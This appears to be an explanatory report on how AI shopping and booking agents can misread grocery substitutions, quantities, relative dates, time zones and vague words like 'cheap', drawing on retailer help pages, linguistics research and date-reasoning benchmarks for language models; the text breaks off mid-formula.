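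Instacart is an American company whose shoppers collect orders from other companies' shops. According to its *Replacements*, customers can name a replacement for each item, ask for a refund, or let the shopper choose the "best match" and send it to them for review. Walmart's *Preselect your order substitutions* lists nearly the same options. Walmart customers who turn on notifications can also approve or reject a substitute while the picker is still in the shop.

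Walmart's system automatically accepts any substitution the customer hasn't replied to, according to *Items rejected by customer*, its help page for delivery drivers. The customer can still refuse the item at the door, but the driver leaves it anyway and the customer has to phone for a refund. Customers who collect their own orders can hand the item back on the spot, according to Walmart Canada's *Help & customer support*.

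The companies also differ on who pays for a more expensive substitute. At Walmart Canada, where best match is the default, the customer pays the higher price. Deliveroo, a British delivery company, also replaces items by default, unless the customer chooses to remove the item or cancel the order. But a shop that picks a more expensive item has to cover the difference, according to Deliveroo's *How to substitute unavailable items*.

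In January 2025, Instacart's help text listed settings that customers could use to narrow "best match", such as similar price, same brand or gluten-free. By December, Instacart had added that shoppers would also use replacements the customer had approved on past orders. The June 2026 version keeps the past approvals but no longer mentions the settings. It adds saved preferences for a few products, such as the ripeness of bananas, and a search for missing items at another branch. If Instacart finds a shopper for that search, it opens a second order, which the customer can cancel without a fee.

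Customers who name no replacement now get one from software. Instacart's *Introducing Grocery Quality Controls* calls this feature Smart Backup.

### How often customers accept a substitute

Venkatesan (2021), in *How Walmart is Using A.I. To Make Smarter Substitutions*, claims that customers accepted over 95% of substitutions after Walmart introduced a model to choose them. Venkatesan was a Walmart executive, and he does not explain how the company counted acceptances. If Walmart already treated silence as consent in 2021, the figure includes customers who never saw the proposed substitution.

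Independent evidence suggests that customers are harder to please. Hoang and Breugelmans cite dissatisfaction rates of 30% to 45% among shoppers who received substitutes. They also ran an experiment with 3,405 people in Britain. Each participant chose a product from a simulated online shelf, then learned that it was out of stock and could accept or refuse a substitute. The substitute had either the same brand or the same flavour as the product they had chosen. For margarine, "flavour" meant the original or the light version.

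| Product | Accepted same brand, other flavour | Accepted same flavour, other brand | Accepted something they had bought before | Accepted something they had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cereal | 21.0% | 40.7% | 62.0% | 29.2% |
| Pizza | 63.1% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 63.8% |
| Crisps | 34.6% | 64.5% | 81.0% | 49.5% |
| Margarine | 65.0% | 55.5% | 84.1% | 50.4% |
| Ketchup | 71.0% | 54.5% | 83.6% | 55.8% |

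Flavour mattered more than brand for cereal, pizza and crisps, but less for margarine and ketchup. Hoang and Breugelmans attribute this to how the products differ. Ketchup brands range from basic to premium, but no flavour of crisps is better than another, so shoppers choose the one they like.

For all five products, people were much more willing to accept something they had bought before. The researchers estimated that, among shoppers with a suitable past purchase, picking one at random would lead to 66% acceptance, and following their rules on brand and flavour would raise this to 75%.

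The comparisons are more reliable than the percentages, because nobody had to pay for the substitute or eat it. Not having to pay may also be why price had no clear effect overall.

Most earlier research concerned customers who learned of a shortage while still shopping and could choose a replacement themselves. In *Opportunities for Active Stock-Out Management in Online Stores*, Breugelmans, Campo and Gijsbrechts compared websites that displayed shortages at once, revealed them only when someone tried to buy the item, or displayed them with a suggested replacement. How the site disclosed shortages affected both whether people bought from the category and what they chose.

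Bad substitutes annoy customers and cost retailers money. RetailWire, a trade publication, reports an estimate that substitution costs retailers $2.66 in labour and lost margin for every $1 of profit margin it recovers. Part of that cost is the time pickers spend trying to reach customers.

### How a substitution model ranks candidates

Comparing every pair of products in a large catalogue would take too much computing, so Instacart's system starts with a shortlist. According to *How Instacart Uses Machine Learning to Suggest Replacements for Out-of-Stock Products* (Machine Learning Times, 2026), a repost of an article by Instacart's engineers, the system collects products that have replaced the missing item before, products from the same category or aisle, and products with similar descriptions. It then narrows these to a couple of hundred based on name similarity and popularity. The shortlist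 includes more than 95% of the replacements that shoppers pick.

A neural network then estimates how likely customers are to approve each candidate. Instacart trained it on the replacements customers chose in its app, the options they saw but did not choose, and products picked at random. In one example, the network estimates a 65.3% chance of approval. The most important factors include the difference in size and the similarity of the brands.

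For products that often run out, Instacart can also look up how customers responded to the same swap in the past. It combines the two scores:

$$\text{final score} = w \times \text{past approval} + (1 - w) \times \text{network score}$$

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(kn + b)}}$$

Here *n* is the number of times shoppers have tried the swap, and Instacart tunes *k* and *b* to get the best rankings. The weight *w* is low when *n* is small and approaches 1 after about 400 attempts. Suppose the network scores a swap at 0.65 but customers have approved it only 40% of the time. With a weight of 0.1, the final score is 0.625. With a weight of 0.95, it falls to about 0.41, because Instacart now has good evidence that customers dislike the swap.

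An earlier version of Instacart's system used one ranking of replacements for every retailer. This favoured national brands, which many shops stock, over each shop's own brand, and customers complained that replacements cost more than what they had ordered. Instacart fixed this by calculating approval rates separately for each retailer. In a trial on live orders, the change reduced problems with replacements.

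These scores are the same for every customer, although other parts of Instacart's system personalise the results. An Instacart engineer interviewed by Machine Learning Times described the goal as a replacement that preserves the customer's intent. But approval rates combine customers who bought the same product for different reasons, so a popular swap can still be useless or dangerous for some of them.

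### A missing carton of oat milk

Suppose a customer orders a one-litre carton of unsweetened oat milk for $3, and the shop has run out. Four candidates remain:

- unsweetened almond milk of the same brand, one litre, $3
- sweetened oat milk of the same brand, one litre, $3
- unsweetened "barista" oat milk, made to froth, from another brand, one litre, $4.50
- unsweetened oat milk from another brand, half a litre, $2

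A simple model might award up to 100 points, with the maximum for each feature in brackets. The weights are invented for this example.

| Candidate | Type (30) | Sweetness (20) | Size (20) | Brand (20) | Price (10) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almond | 15 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 85 |
| Sweetened oat | 30 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 10 | 80 |
| Barista oat | 30 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 75 |
| Small oat | 30 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 65 |

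Almond milk is the closest match to the oat milk order because only the type of milk differs. Whether it is a good substitute depends on why the customer wanted oat milk.

If she is allergic to nuts, the model has to treat the allergy as a hard constraint and remove almond milk before ranking the rest. Lowering almond milk's score for type would not be enough, because even with no points for type it would score 70 and beat the small carton of oat milk. Once almond milk is removed, sweetened oat milk comes first, assuming its label shows no risk from nuts.

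If she needs 750 ml for a white sauce, one small carton is not enough, but two would be. Sweetened oat milk would spoil the lasagne. Almond milk again ranks first, followed by barista oat milk.

If she puts it in her coffee, no candidate is ruled out, but the weights change. She probably cares about the taste and much less about carton size. With 50 points for type, 30 for sweetness, 10 for price and 5 each for size and brand, the ranking of the candidates is almost reversed.

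| Purpose | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | Almond (85) | Sweetened oat (80) | Barista oat (75) | Small oat (65) |
| Nut allergy | Sweetened oat (80) | Barista oat (75) | Small oat (65) | Almond ruled out |
| White sauce | Almond (85) | Barista oat (75) | Small oat, if she gets two | Sweetened oat ruled out |
| Coffee | Barista oat (90) | Small oat (87.5) | Almond (75) | Sweetened oat (70) |

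The order is the same for all three purposes, but the best choice is different for each, and the best choice for the sauce could put someone with a nut allergy in hospital.

Past purchases may help an agent guess why a customer wants an item. Instacart's *Introducing Smart Shop* gives the example of chicken breast, which is low in carbohydrates but which many people buy for other reasons. The company uses language models to look for patterns across a customer's shopping. Coffee beans in the basket make it more likely that an item is for coffee, but an absence of nuts is poor evidence of an allergy.

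### When a brand name is a requirement

A brand name is a hard constraint if the principal would rather go without than accept another brand. It stands for a type of product if any brand would do, as when people ask for "Kleenex" and mean tissues. Often it is only a preference, and she would take another brand if hers were out of stock.

A shopper who asks for Kleenex may mean that brand or any tissues. An agent usually doesn't have to decide which she means if Kleenex is in stock at a normal price, because buying it satisfies both readings. It does have to decide if Kleenex is out of stock, or if she has asked for the cheapest option and the shop's own tissues cost half as much.

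Some products have to fit a device the shopper already owns. A cheaper brand of razor blades or coffee capsules is useless if it doesn't fit the shopper's razor or coffee machine.

How the customer placed the order also matters. On a shop's website, she can't buy ketchup without selecting a particular brand, so choosing Heinz is weak evidence that she would refuse anything else. In Hoang and Breugelmans' experiment, 54.5% of the ketchup buyers who were offered the same type from another brand accepted it. A customer instructing an agent can type just "ketchup", so if she types "Heinz ketchup", the extra word suggests that she cares about the brand, just as "oat milk" is more informative than "milk". "Kleenex" is weaker evidence of a brand preference because it replaces "tissues" instead of adding to it.

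Walmart recommends "no substitutions" for brand-specific snacks, exact sizes and specialty ingredients, and "best match" for everyday milk and bread. This is sensible for most shoppers, but the advice is based on how ordinary a product is. "Best match" is a particularly poor choice for bread if the shopper has coeliac disease, because the substitute might contain gluten, which they cannot eat.

### Some, six and a dozen

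"Some bananas" rules out a single banana and probably fifty, but the agent still has to choose a number in between. The household's usual order is a good guide, and if there isn't one, the agent can buy a normal bunch. A wrong guess does little harm, and the agent can mention the number in its summary.

A principal may ask for "six bananas" when the shop sells bananas by the bunch. If each bunch has five, an agent that enters 6 in the website's quantity box will order thirty bananas. The agent understood the request but entered the wrong quantity. To avoid this, it should multiply the number in the box by the number of items in each pack and compare the result with the number requested. For example, if the principal wants 24 cans of cola and the shop sells them in packs of 24, the agent should enter 1, because entering 24 would order 576 cans.

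An agent can multiply correctly and still order the wrong amount if it has misunderstood what the principal was counting. "Two coffees" means two cups in a café but two jars or bags in a supermarket order. "Two yogurts" could mean two pots or two packs of four. When the unit is unclear, the agent has to make an assumption, which it should report before paying.

Pack sizes also may not match the amount needed. If a recipe needs ten eggs and the shop sells boxes of six, the agent should buy two boxes, even though two eggs will be left over. Rounding down to one box would leave the cook four eggs short.

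In an old joke, a woman asks her programmer husband to buy a carton of milk and, "if they have eggs, get a dozen". The shop has eggs, so he comes home with twelve cartons of milk. The grammar allows "a dozen" to mean either eggs or cartons of milk, so his reading is no more literal than hers, although people tell the joke as a story about taking words too literally.

Listeners choose eggs because whether a shop has eggs doesn't normally affect how much milk anyone needs. The same sentence pattern can have the other meaning when the condition changes. In "Get a carton of oat milk, and if it's on offer, get six", listeners understand six cartons, since a discount is a good reason to buy more. An agent therefore can't rely on a rule such as "the number refers to the last thing mentioned" and has to work out why the condition would affect the quantity.

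### Deciding before the shelf is empty

The most useful lesson from online grocers is to record a substitution preference for each item when the customer places the order. She knows what the milk is for and has time to answer then, but she may be in a meeting when the picker finds the shelf empty.

In an older post, Instacart said that about half of its customers left the choice of substitutes to the shopper. One woman who tested Instacart's mobile site for the Baymard Institute, a company that studies how people use websites, wanted no substitutions. The default was "best match", and she refused to change it item by item because the site was too slow.

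Instacart reduces the work by prompting customers about items that are likely to run out and reusing their choices on later orders. Every 30 days, it also asks them to review saved preferences, such as banana ripeness. If the shop has only green bananas, Instacart tells shoppers to pick the closest match and photograph it, and the customer gets the photo in the chat, according to *Introducing customer preferences to make it easier to get it right*.

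An AI agent makes it easier for a customer to record her preferences, because she can give a reason in a few words instead of filling in a form for each product. "Oat milk for coffee" is enough to rank all four cartons. The agent could turn it into an instruction a picker can follow: "If unavailable, get any brand of barista oat milk up to $5, otherwise refund." Delivery platforms can already store part of this. Uber's system for retailers can automatically refund an item, replace it or wait for approval, depending on the customer's choice.

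Customers who approve the basket still need to give such an instruction. Adams writes in *From idea to your cart in seconds* that Instacart's own AI assistant offers alternatives to unavailable items and finalises nothing without the customer's explicit action. But the customer reviews the basket before checkout, and an item can still run out afterwards. If the picker then sends a question, an agent could answer within seconds, which removes the retailers' main reason for not asking. The agent will only give a good answer if it already knows what the item is for.

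A saved instruction can also be wrong for a later order. Suppose the customer approves almond milk for a white sauce, and the agent saves it as her replacement for oat milk. Two months later she orders oat milk for a guest who is allergic to nuts, and the shop runs out again. If the agent had saved "almond is fine for sauces", the note would show that her earlier approval might not apply.

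## Relative dates, clock times and time zones

Booking forms require calendar dates, so an agent has to convert relative dates such as "tomorrow" and "next Friday". To do this, it needs a reference time to count from, a calendar rule, such as whether "next Friday" means the coming Friday or the one after, and a place, because two cities can be on different dates. People seldom mention any of these, so an agent can silently assume all three in a single booking.

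### A Tokyo hotel booked from Los Angeles

A traveller in Los Angeles writes at 20:00 on Wednesday 2 December 2026, "Book me a hotel in Tokyo for tomorrow, and another one for next Friday." It is already 13:00 on Thursday in Tokyo.

| Clock the agent uses | Today | Tomorrow | The coming Friday | The Friday after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Wednesday 2 December | Thursday 3 December | 4 December, in two days | 11 December |
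| Tokyo | Thursday 3 December | Friday 4 December | 4 December, which is tomorrow | 11 December |

People normally say "tomorrow" by the clock where they are, which suggests 3 December. But a flight from Los Angeles to Tokyo takes about twelve hours, so even if the traveller took off the moment she sent the message, she would land at about 01:00 on Friday 4 December. If she is flying from Los Angeles, she probably needs a room for the night of the 4th, or for the night of the 3rd if she wants a bed as soon as she lands. If the room is for a colleague who is already in Tokyo, 3 December is again the obvious reading.

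Each date in the request also limits what the other can mean. If "tomorrow" is Friday 4 December, "next Friday" must be the 11th, because nobody would ask for two hotels on the same night and call that night both "tomorrow" and "next Friday". If "tomorrow" is the 3rd, "next Friday" could still be the 4th or the 11th, since she may want to change hotels after one night.

The agent's software may use neither city's time. If it counts from the date in Greenwich, as the Amadeus hotel search does when it receives no date, it will start from Thursday 3 December and book the 4th. That may happen to be the date the traveller wanted. An agent that works in the background may also start the job after midnight in Los Angeles. If it looks up the date then, its "tomorrow" will be a day later than the traveller's.

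In winter, Los Angeles and Tokyo are on different dates for 17 hours a day. A developer in California who tested the agent only at six in the morning would never see the problem, because the two cities are on the same date then.

### People disagree too

English speakers mean different things by "next Friday", so an agent can't settle the date by learning how they use the phrase. In YouGov's *Younger Britons back 'this weekend', but older folks prefer 'next weekend'*, 56% of Britons surveyed on a Monday and Tuesday said they would call the coming weekend "next weekend", while 40% said "this weekend".

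What Britons called the coming weekend depended heavily on their age. Among people aged 18 to 29, 59% called it "this weekend" and 30% "next weekend", while about 70% of those over 50 called it "next weekend". Almost half of the youngest group used "next weekend" only for the weekend after the coming one. An agent that books the coming weekend when asked for "next weekend" will therefore usually be right for a Briton of 60 and usually wrong for one of 25. Even if it knew the customer's age, it would often book the wrong weekend.

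How people interpret a phrase like "next Saturday" depends a lot on how far away the day is. Antidote's *There's Always Next Week* (2020), an article from a maker of writing software, gives the example of an invitation for "next Saturday" sent on Tuesday 2 June. Many native speakers would turn up on 13 June and others on 6 June. If the invitation went out on Friday 5 June, everyone should expect the 13th, because the host would have called the 6th "tomorrow". In *See you next Tuesday*, a bachelor's essay at Lund University, Wohlin (2019) reported that participants found such phrases most ambiguous when the nearest possible day was three or four days away, and least ambiguous when it was one day away.

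Region may matter as well. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Schedulers stumble over what ‘next’ week means*, people in Scotland, Northern Ireland and much of the United States tend to mean the later day, while people in southern England tend to mean the nearer one. YouGov found that age rather than region divided its respondents, though it asked about weekends. If the Monitor is right, the traveller in Los Angeles more likely means 11 December, but this isn't certain.

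Instructions to change a booking can also be ambiguous. In 1998 Matthew McGlone and Jennifer Harding told people that a meeting planned for next Wednesday had been "moved forward two days" and asked them for the new day. People who picture themselves moving through time take "forward" to mean later and answer Friday, while those who picture events moving towards them take it to mean earlier and answer Monday.

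Participants first read sentences based on one picture or the other, such as "we passed the deadline two days ago" or "the deadline passed two days ago". According to *Moving beyond Next Wednesday* (Feist and Duffy, 2015), participants then strongly tended to interpret the meeting sentence using the same picture. Lera Boroditsky and Michael Ramscar later used the same question to study how thinking about space affects thinking about time. They found that people who had just got off a plane were more likely to say Friday than people waiting to meet someone.

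Later studies have not found a standard answer in English. Some report a slight preference for Friday and others a preference for Monday. An agent told to "move my Wednesday dinner forward two days" therefore has little evidence of the intended day except the principal's calendar. If she is free on Monday and away on Friday, Monday is the better guess.

### Where travel dates go wrong

Hotels charge by the night, but people often plan in days. "Three days in Tokyo from Friday 4 December" could mean two nights, leaving on Sunday, or three nights, leaving on Monday. A hotel booking covers the night of the check-in date but not the night of the check-out date. If the traveller says she is in Tokyo "from the 4th to the 6th" and the agent copies both dates into the booking form, she gets two nights, although she may have meant to sleep there on the 6th too.

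A flight that leaves New York on Friday evening lands in London on Saturday morning. If the agent books a London hotel from Friday, the traveller pays for a night she spends on the plane, and the hotel may treat her as a no-show and release the room. Most people would say that a plane leaving at 00:30 on Friday leaves on Thursday night, but an agent that searches for departures on Thursday's date will miss it and may offer the 00:30 flight on Thursday instead, a full day too early.

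Crossing the international date line makes the arrival date harder to guess. A twelve-hour flight that leaves Los Angeles at 23:00 on Thursday 3 December lands in Tokyo at 04:00 on Saturday 5 December. A traveller who wants to go straight to bed needs a room for Friday night, even though she is still in the air all Friday evening, Tokyo time. A ten-hour flight back that leaves Tokyo at 17:00 on a Saturday lands in Los Angeles at 10:00 the same Saturday, seven hours before it left by local time. Honolulu and the Pacific island of Kiritimati show the same time of day but are always one date apart, so a traveller who compares only the clock times would miss the difference.

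"Free cancellation until midnight on 4 December" could mean the start or the end of the 4th, and the deadline is normally in the hotel's local time. Even if it means the end of the day, 23:59 at a Tokyo hotel is 06:59 that morning in Los Angeles, so a traveller in Los Angeles who cancels at 19:00 on the 4th is twelve hours late.

Americans read 03/04 as 4 March, and most Europeans read it as 3 April. For 132 days of the year, swapping the day and month gives another valid date. The scoring rules in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) accept any valid reading of an ambiguous date. That is fair in a test of reading dates, but someone booking a flight needs the agent to choose the date they meant. An agent can also create this ambiguity when it writes dates. In *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025), many models didn't keep to the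 day, month, year order they were told to use.

"Half six" means 6:30 in Britain, but the similar German phrase "halb sechs" means 5:30. A German visitor who asks in English for a table at "half six" may want it an hour earlier than a British agent would assume. The agent can at least be confident that a dinner booking is for the evening, but a taxi to the airport could be for the morning or the evening.

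Clock changes skip some times and repeat others. In Los Angeles, clocks go from 01:59 to 03:00 on 14 March 2027, so no taxi can come at 02:30 that morning. On 7 November, 01:30 happens twice. Japan doesn't change its clocks, so from March to November the time difference with Los Angeles is 16 hours instead of 17. An agent that has saved "Tokyo is 17 hours ahead" in its notes will be wrong by an hour for most of the year.

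### How software turns a phrase into a date

Programs could interpret relative dates long before language models became popular. TIMEX3, part of the TimeML annotation scheme, is a standard for marking time expressions in a text and recording what each one refers to. In the traveller's message, a TIMEX3 annotation would mark "tomorrow" as a date and, if the annotator used Los Angeles time, give it the value 2026-12-03.

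HeidelTime (2010) and SUTime (2012) produce such annotations automatically with hand-written rules. They match known patterns, such as "in" followed by a number and "weeks", and apply the corresponding calculation to a reference time. For a news article, the reference time is usually the publication date. *Reproducing Omitted Temporal Expressions in Japanese News for Retrieval-Augmented Applications* (2026) also uses the publication date to work out dates that an article omits. For a booking, the reference time should be when the principal sent the request.

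TimeML has trouble with phrases that don't fit a single calendar unit, such as "every Monday for the past three weeks". A newer scheme, SCATE, builds these from smaller parts. It treats "Friday" as an endless series of Fridays and has operators that select from it. *A Semantic Parsing Framework for End-to-End Time Normalization* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2025) turns SCATE into a Python library, so that a language model can write a short program for each phrase and running the program gives the date.

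In this library, the operator Next selects the closest following Friday. It gives 4 December from both Wednesday 2 December and Thursday 3 December, although hardly anyone calls tomorrow "next Friday". To get 11 December, the model has to use a different operator, After, and count two Fridays forward. The program runs without errors with either operator, so this doesn't show that the model picked the date the speaker meant.

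Leaving date arithmetic to fixed code still makes errors easier to trace. *Reliable Extraction of Clinical Follow-Up Instructions* (2026) describes a medical system in which a neural model finds phrases such as "within five weeks" and fixed code converts them to dates. If a date is wrong, either the model picked the wrong phrase or the code converted it wrongly, and a person can check both. A booking agent built this way could log the phrase, the reference time, the rule and the resulting date.

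Written instructions don't always settle which calendar rule to use, either. *PACE* (2026), a benchmark of user requests with hidden conflicts, includes instructions to resolve phrases like "this Friday" and "next Tuesday" against a reference date, using the most natural interpretation for an ordinary user. YouGov's respondents disagree about what that interpretation is. The instructions are more useful for past dates, because they treat a booking request that resolves to one as invalid. An agent could apply the same test before it searches.

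### How well language models do

Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025), in *Around the World in 24 Hours*, gave eight open models a date and time in one city and asked about the time there or elsewhere. The questions covered 289 cities in 37 time zones. The best model, Llama 3 70B, was nearly perfect at adding hours within the same city but much worse at converting to another city's time. The models often gave both cities' time zones correctly when asked directly but failed to combine them. Stating the time zones in the question helped, mostly for places whose time zones the models could already give correctly.

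*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026) introduces CivilTime-Bench, which covers clock changes, date-line crossings, business days and relative days such as "the Monday after next". GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, did best of seven models on 500 questions that a language model wrote and people checked.

Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 interpret time expressions in news articles, either by writing SCATE code or by giving dates directly, and compared the results. *SPAN* (2025) tested conversion between calendar systems, which an agent might need when someone asks for a hotel over Lunar New Year.

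| Test | Task | Models | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holtermann and colleagues | Current time in another city | Llama 3 70B | 56.1% |
| Holtermann and colleagues | Time in another city some hours from now | Llama 3 70B | 33.4% |
| *When 1+1 ≠ 2* | 500 realistic questions | GPT-5-nano | 73.2% |
| *When 1+1 ≠ 2* | Relative days | Best of three small open models | 24.2% |
| *When 1+1 ≠ 2* | Date-line crossings | Best of three small open models | 1.9% |
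| Su and colleagues | News phrases, by writing code | Claude 3.7 | 49% |
| Su and colleagues | News phrases, directly | Claude 3.7 | 38% |
| *SPAN* | Conversion between calendars | Average of all models | 34.5% |

These figures are a poor guide to the agents people use in late 2026. Most of the models are small or old, and a booking agent can call a calendar library instead of working out a date itself. The scoring is also strict. CivilTime-Bench gives no credit for a time that is right except for its UTC offset, and it accepts only one reading of "next Monday", though many people would choose the other. Su and colleagues' test gave no points for a phrase the model failed to spot, but a booking agent is less likely to miss the only date in a short request.

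On CivilTime-Bench, models rounded unusual offsets, such as Nepal's 5 hours and 45 minutes, converted in the wrong direction across the date line, chose the wrong occurrence of an hour that repeats when clocks go back, and miscounted weekends. Training on 60,011 artificial examples raised four models' scores to between 75% and 87% on similar questions, but the three with valid results on the realistic set scored only 37% to 45% on it. A model can therefore learn the arithmetic and still make mistakes when a request is worded differently.

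Other tests found mistakes that would matter in a booking. In one case in *ProEvent* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage events, the model Qwen3-32B failed to turn a weekday into a date. Models also failed to add events that had a date but no time yet, as many trips do at first. In *SPAN*, accuracy dropped sharply for future dates, which every booking involves.

Language models may mishandle dates partly because they split text into short pieces called tokens, which can break a date in odd places. *Date Fragments* (2025) tested this with 21 date formats and found that larger models quickly put the pieces back together, so the splitting may matter less for a large agent than for a small one running on a phone.

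Even people who write test queries about dates can forget to state the reference time. Ellis, Gurung and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Open Earth Science as Fast and Accessible as Natural Language*, built an assistant that finds satellite images of floods, burn scars and crops. They wrote just over 100 test queries with scientists and checked them several times by hand. A language model then flagged 42 answers that depended on a current date the query didn't give. The team fixed this by adding a sentence such as "Today is June 4, 2024" to the query. A booking agent's developer can add such a sentence automatically, as long as the date comes from the principal's clock.

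Reading dates was still the assistant's hardest task. When Llama 3.1 405B's date didn't match the expected answer, it had usually broken an instruction, for example by listing every day in a range instead of the first and last. It clearly misread the date in 3% of its answers. In another 2%, its answer was as reasonable as the expected one, because a phrase like "this week" can mean a week that starts on Sunday or Monday.

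### Repeating the full date before payment

The agent can reduce this risk by stating the date in full before it pays, as Antidote advises people to do with each other. For the Tokyo booking, it could write: "Check in Friday 4 December 2026, check out Saturday 5 December, one night. Free cancellation ends at 23:59 on Thursday 3 December in Tokyo, which is 06:59 on Thursday in Los Angeles." This message spells out several assumptions that would otherwise be silent, so the user can catch the error if the agent misunderstood the request.

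Each part of the message helps catch a different mistake. The weekday shows which date 03/04 means, because 4 March 2027 is a Thursday and 3 April 2027 is a Saturday. The number of nights reveals a wrong check-out date. Naming the city is safer than using an abbreviation such as CST, which can mean Central Standard Time in America or China Standard Time.

Showing the weekday doesn't clarify "next Friday", since 4 and 11 December are both Fridays. A traveller who expects Friday and sees "Friday" may not check the date beside it. Adding "two days from now" or "nine days from now" would make the difference hard to miss.

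The agent also can't catch the traveller's own mistake by repeating the date. If she believes the conference opens on Friday when it opens on Thursday, the agent will repeat the wrong day and she will confirm it. To catch the mistake, the agent has to look up the conference.

Bookings can also have the right dates and still not fit together. If the agent books the flight that lands in Tokyo at 04:00 on Saturday and a hotel from Saturday, the traveller may approve both, because she asked for a hotel when she arrives. But if check-in opens at 15:00, she will wait about eleven hours for her room. An agent with access to both bookings should compare the landing time with the check-in time and report the gap, for example "You land eleven hours before check-in."

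Finally, the agent can tell the user one date and enter another in the booking form. It should fill in the form first, then take the dates for its message from the merchant's final checkout page instead of from its own notes. It can still misread that page. If a British hotel site shows "04/12/2026" and the agent reads it the American way, it will report 12 April instead of 4 December.

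## Cheap, nearby and soon: words without a fixed threshold

"Next Friday" can mean either of two dates, and the traveller has one of them in mind. "Cheap" is harder to interpret, because a traveller who asks for a cheap hotel may not have an exact price limit in mind. An agent that filters hotels by price still has to enter one. "Nearby" and "soon" pose the same problem for distance and time.

### A scale, a threshold and a comparison class

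Linguists call "cheap" a gradable adjective because a hotel can be more or less cheap. To apply the word, a listener needs a scale, which here is price. She also needs a threshold, the highest price that still counts as cheap, and a comparison class, the hotels she is comparing this one with. A $150 room may be cheap for Manhattan but expensive for a village in Ohio.

Some gradable adjectives have a more definite threshold. In *Scale Structure, Degree Modification, and the Semantics of Gradable Predicates*, Kennedy and McNally distinguish absolute standards from standards that are relative to a context. "Full" is absolute because its scale has an end, and a hotel with no rooms left is at that end. "Cheap" is relative. One test is whether the word goes with "completely". A hotel can be completely full but not completely cheap. Prices stop at zero, but nobody uses zero as the threshold for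 "cheap", because then only free rooms would qualify.

An agent can usually treat an absolute word as a hard constraint. A traveller who wants a fully refundable room, for example, won't accept a 90% refund. But people also use absolute words loosely. Xiang, Kennedy and colleagues, in *Pragmatic Reasoning and Semantic Convention*, give the example of a theatre owner who complains to a band's manager that the theatre was empty when a few seats were taken. He could not say the same to a detective who wants to know whether a suspect was in the audience. Similarly, a beach can be "empty" with a few people on it, while someone with an allergy who asks for "nut-free" food means no nuts at all.

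### One dollar at a time

If a $60 room is cheap, a $61 room must be cheap too, because nobody cares about a dollar. By the same reasoning, a $62 room is cheap, and after 340 one-dollar steps, so is a $400 room. Philosophers call this the sorites paradox, from the Greek word for a heap. Kennedy points out in *The Sorites Paradox in Linguistics* that it also affects phrases such as "near the ocean".

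One answer is that the threshold is uncertain. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between $60 and $400, each one-dollar step has a 99.7% chance of not crossing it, so each step seems safe even though all 340 steps together are certain to cross it.

Unlike "cheap", "cheaper" needs no threshold, since an $80 room is cheaper than an $81 room whatever counts as cheap. Software can therefore sort prices without one, which makes it tempting for developers to replace "cheap" with a comparison.

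People sometimes use a plain adjective, such as "tall" or "cheap", to compare two things, but only if the difference is large. In Kennedy's example, a speaker can say "the tall one" to pick out the taller of two people who are 1.75 and 1.5 metres tall. If the shorter person is 1.745 metres tall, the speaker has to say "the taller one". Similarly, an agent that offers two hotels at $80 and $240 can act on the reply "the cheap one". If it believes the hotels cost $150 and $151, the same reply suggests that the traveller is looking at different prices, and the agent should check.

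### Ten hotels

A search for the night of the conference finds ten hotels, at $60, $75, $80, $95, $110, $120, $150, $180, $240 and $400. The three most expensive are the only ones with five stars. The table shows which hotels count as cheap under four simple rules.

| Rule | All ten hotels | Five-star hotels only |
|---|---|---|
| Below the median | $60, $75, $80, $95, $110 | $180 |
| Lowest quarter | $60, $75 and perhaps $80 | $180 |
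| Single lowest price | $60 | $180 |
| At most $100 | $60, $75, $80, $95 | None |

A quarter of ten hotels is two and a half, so whether the $80 hotel belongs in the lowest quarter depends on how the software rounds. The median of all ten prices is $115, but it changes when the list does. If the $400 hotel sells out, the median falls to $110 and the $110 hotel no longer counts as cheap, though its price hasn't changed. A booking site could also raise the median to $180 by adding five hotels at $500, and the $120 and $150 rooms would then count as cheap.

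If the traveller asks for a cheap five-star hotel, the best answer is the one at $180, although seven of the ten hotels cost less. An agent with a fixed limit of $100 would report that the city has no cheap five-star hotels. If a trade fair doubled every price in the city, the lowest would be $120, and the same agent would find no cheap hotels at all.

The traveller may also have a different comparison class in mind. A $150 room may seem cheap to her if she usually pays $250 a night, and an $80 room may not seem cheap if she is comparing hotels with hostels.

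Suppose a traveller asks an agent to book a cheap hotel for a conference. One hotel costs $60 but has shared bathrooms and is next to the airport. Another costs $75, has private bathrooms and is a short walk from the conference. An agent that replaces "cheap" with "sort by lowest price" and books the first result gets the $60 room. Both hotels are cheap, so the word gives the agent no reason to choose the worse one to save $15. The traveller could have asked for the cheapest hotel but didn't. Replacing "cheap" with the more precise "cheapest" is a literalising error, because the agent minimises the price and neglects her other needs.

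An agent that looks for a "cheap" hotel and sets a limit of $100 without telling the user makes a silent assumption, and the user doesn't find out about a $110 hotel opposite the conference centre. The agent could keep the limit and write, "I looked for rooms up to $100. There is also one at $110 across the street from the conference."

### Inferring the threshold and the price together

Daniel Lassiter and Noah Goodman extended the Rational Speech Acts model to words whose thresholds the listener doesn't know in advance. For a word like "cheap", the listener works out the threshold and the price together, by considering which combinations would have led a sensible speaker to use the word.

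Imagine that a friend who stayed in one of the ten hotels says, "My hotel was cheap." Let *p* be its price and θ the threshold. A literal listener who knew the threshold would rule out every hotel above it:

$$L_0(p \mid \text{cheap}, \theta) \propto \begin{cases} P(p) & \text{if } p \le \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The speaker chooses between saying "cheap" and saying nothing, as in the basic model. The pragmatic listener then considers every pair of price and threshold:

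$$L_1(p, \theta \mid \text{cheap}) \propto S_1(\text{cheap} \mid p, \theta)\,P(p)\,P(\theta)$$

To put numbers on this, assume that the friend was equally likely to stay in any of the hotels and that the threshold is equally likely to be any of the ten prices. Set the speaker's rationality α to 4 and the penalty for saying "cheap" to 1. If *k* hotels are at or below the threshold, a speaker who stayed in one of them says "cheap" with this probability:

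$$S_1 = \frac{1}{1 + (k\,e/10)^4}$$

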